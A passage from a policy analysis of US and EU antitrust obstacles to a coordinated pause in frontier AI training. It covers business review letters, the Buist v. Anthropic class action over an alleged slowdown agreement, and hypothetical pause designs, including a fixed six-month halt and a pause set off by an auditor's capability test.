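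Congress has been no more dependable. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier that year. But subscribers who sued the companies in September wrote that Congress had still not enacted an exemption. By November, Amodei was proposing principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and listing what Anthropic had done voluntarily to follow them.

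In May 2026 the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, also asked the agencies for guidance on AI safety and security cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics passed on Anthropic's statement that greater clarity would help it determine whether and how developers can work together on safety standards. Neither request shows that the agencies would approve a pause, since they could just as well issue guidance explaining that they would not.

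On the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel, one expert thought a business review letter "would seem well suited to the issue". Another wanted regulation in advance, saying the major developers had already proved that they do not act on the incentive to keep AI safe. A third feared a slippery slope if companies coordinated openly without an exemption or guidance. The answers are few and anonymous, so they can't be taken as the profession's view. Even so, it is striking that business review letters came up, because the Chamber had not listed them as an option.

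The expert who thought a letter well suited to the problem also wished for more confidence "that today's antitrust agencies would perform better". Concern about political control of the agencies has grown since 2025. The Antitrust Division is part of the Justice Department and answers to the president, although administrations of both parties have usually left individual cases to its officials. In July 2025 the department dismissed Roger Alford, one of the Division's most senior officials, who then said publicly that politically connected lobbyists had influenced a merger settlement. The FTC has more than one commissioner partly so that no president controls it completely, but Trump removed both of its Democratic members in March 2025.

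Political control could hurt developers even if they got their letter. An administration that approved a pause because it liked the applicants would give the next administration a reason to revisit the letter, as happened to the engineers' association IEEE over its patent policy. The approving administration could also want something in return. Fortune reported in July that the government had spent two months restricting some frontier models and selectively releasing others, with few rules and little transparency. A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next model is in a poor position to bargain over the terms of a letter.

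The politics in Europe are different but not clearly more favorable to a pause. According to a Law360 headline, the EU's antitrust chief thinks competition in AI reduces risk, which is nearly the opposite of the developers' argument for a pause.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California, without waiting for an agency decision. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduced the value of a subscription. They ask for triple damages, a court order against the conduct and a jury trial.

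Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint almost entirely from public statements. They have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The confirmation came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said three days after the essay that OpenAI's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier.

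The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver, an important part of their complaint, proves the companies knew they were coordinating, since a company acting alone would not need permission. They use Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption as proof of intent. They do not allege that the companies' fears about safety are fake. According to Fortune, they object to the companies going ahead without an exemption, not to their asking Congress for one.

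Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), competitors in the United States have been able to lobby the government together without breaking antitrust law, even if what they want would hurt a rival. Asking for a waiver is lobbying, so the request alone is very unlikely to be a violation. But in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed trial judges to admit evidence of lobbying if it helps show the purpose of something else the companies did.

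The case has obvious weaknesses. After *Twombly*, the plaintiffs need facts that suggest the companies actually agreed to slow down, and publicly agreeing that AI should move more slowly is not a promise to do so. They also have to show that subscribers lost something, and it is hard to see which product had become worse within six days of an essay's publication. Lehane's remark probably helps them most, because it describes work the companies had already done together, but they could have spent those weeks on tests and warnings without discussing pace.

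None of the four companies had answered a request for comment by the day after the filing. Their natural first defense would be that each chief executive was stating his own opinion. Defendants in a class action often get two months or more to respond, so even a ruling on that defense would be quick if it came before 2027.

A letter would both help and hurt the developers in a case like this. Developers that asked first and waited for an answer could not be accused of going ahead regardless. But the plaintiffs would no longer need to infer an agreement from essays and social media posts, because the developers would have sent the government a complete copy and the government would have published the request. The dispute would then be about whether the agreement was unreasonable, and the letter might persuade a judge on that question but would not bind one.

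Damages could be large. Suppose 40 million Americans pay $20 a month for an AI subscription, and a jury finds that a six-month pause made those subscriptions 5 percent less valuable. The subscribers paid $4.8 billion over the six months, so they lost $240 million. After tripling, the award would be $720 million. Business customers would have their own claims.

A court order may be a greater threat than damages. The *Buist* plaintiffs want both. If customers won a court order during a pause, they could end the pause, perhaps when the developers most wanted it to continue. Neither a letter nor a law that only limits damages would prevent that.

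### A fixed six-month halt

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause (*Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause*, 2026) that would have covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Suppose five developers sign a contract to stop all training runs above a certain size from January 1 to June 30, and ask the Justice Department for a letter.

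This pause is easy to describe because it has a clear limit, a start and an end, and an inspector could monitor the data centres. On nearly every other point, it is the worse of the two to bring to a competition authority. The developers would stop whether or not any model was dangerous, so they could not present the halt as part of a testing programme. It would look like a naked output restriction, and the Division would probably refuse to clear it even if officials sympathised.

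Six months is a long time in AI, although the developers could argue otherwise. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete on its own has doubled roughly every four months, according to figures that Felstead cites from the evaluation group METR. On that trend, customers would miss a nearly threefold increase during a six-month pause. The same figure supports the case for pausing, since dangerous abilities may be growing just as fast, but a plaintiff could also use it to show how much customers lost.

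The review might last longer than the pause, since business review letters took about 190 days on average from 2014 to 2018 and the pause would last 181 days. ProMarket cites the pandemic letters as evidence that the process can move quickly, while Just Security considers it too slow for urgent cooperation. The process can be quick in some cases and too slow in others, but a pause in AI training has little in common with a plan to supply more masks and medicines.

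A coordinated pause could also easily leave out a major developer. Just Security notes that SpaceXAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. A halt arranged among the forum's members would therefore let one large rival keep training, which in Europe would make it harder to prove that the pause had a benefit.

### A pause after a failed test

Suppose each of the five developers signs a separate contract with an independent auditor. The auditor tests every new model for the ability to break into hospital computers, and any model that scores above 50 fails. The developer of a failed model stops work on it, and the auditor tells the other four developers to stop work on similar models until the auditor has checked a fix.

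Officials would have more grounds for a favorable letter. The auditor's results would be outside evidence of a specific danger, and the developers could argue that nobody would report a failure honestly if rivals were free to exploit it. But a court would probably still see that one company's failure stops another company's work, even though the contracts are separate.

The word "similar" would cause problems. If it means any model of about the same size, one failure could stop the whole industry. If it means any model trained in the same way, the auditor has to know every developer's methods, and being told to stop may teach a developer something about a rival's methods.

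The developers could make their request much stronger by dropping the duty to stop when another developer fails. The auditor would tell every developer what the danger was and how to test for it, and each would stop only if its own model scored above 50. This is close to a shared condition for release. Such a condition is still hard to clear, but *Allied Tube* at least allows courts to weigh that kind of agreement.

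The narrower scheme would also lose some of the safety benefit. If the limit is 50, and one developer's model scores 55 while a rival's scores 45 halfway through training, both developers stop under Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Under the narrower one, the rival keeps going and may win customers while the first developer works on a fix. But the rival cannot get far ahead by making its model better at breaking into hospitals, because it also has to stop at 50. The developers would still race below the limit. That might be acceptable if the auditor had set the limit well short of real danger, but if the limit was too high or the auditor had tested for the wrong thing, they would keep racing toward a danger that nobody had measured.
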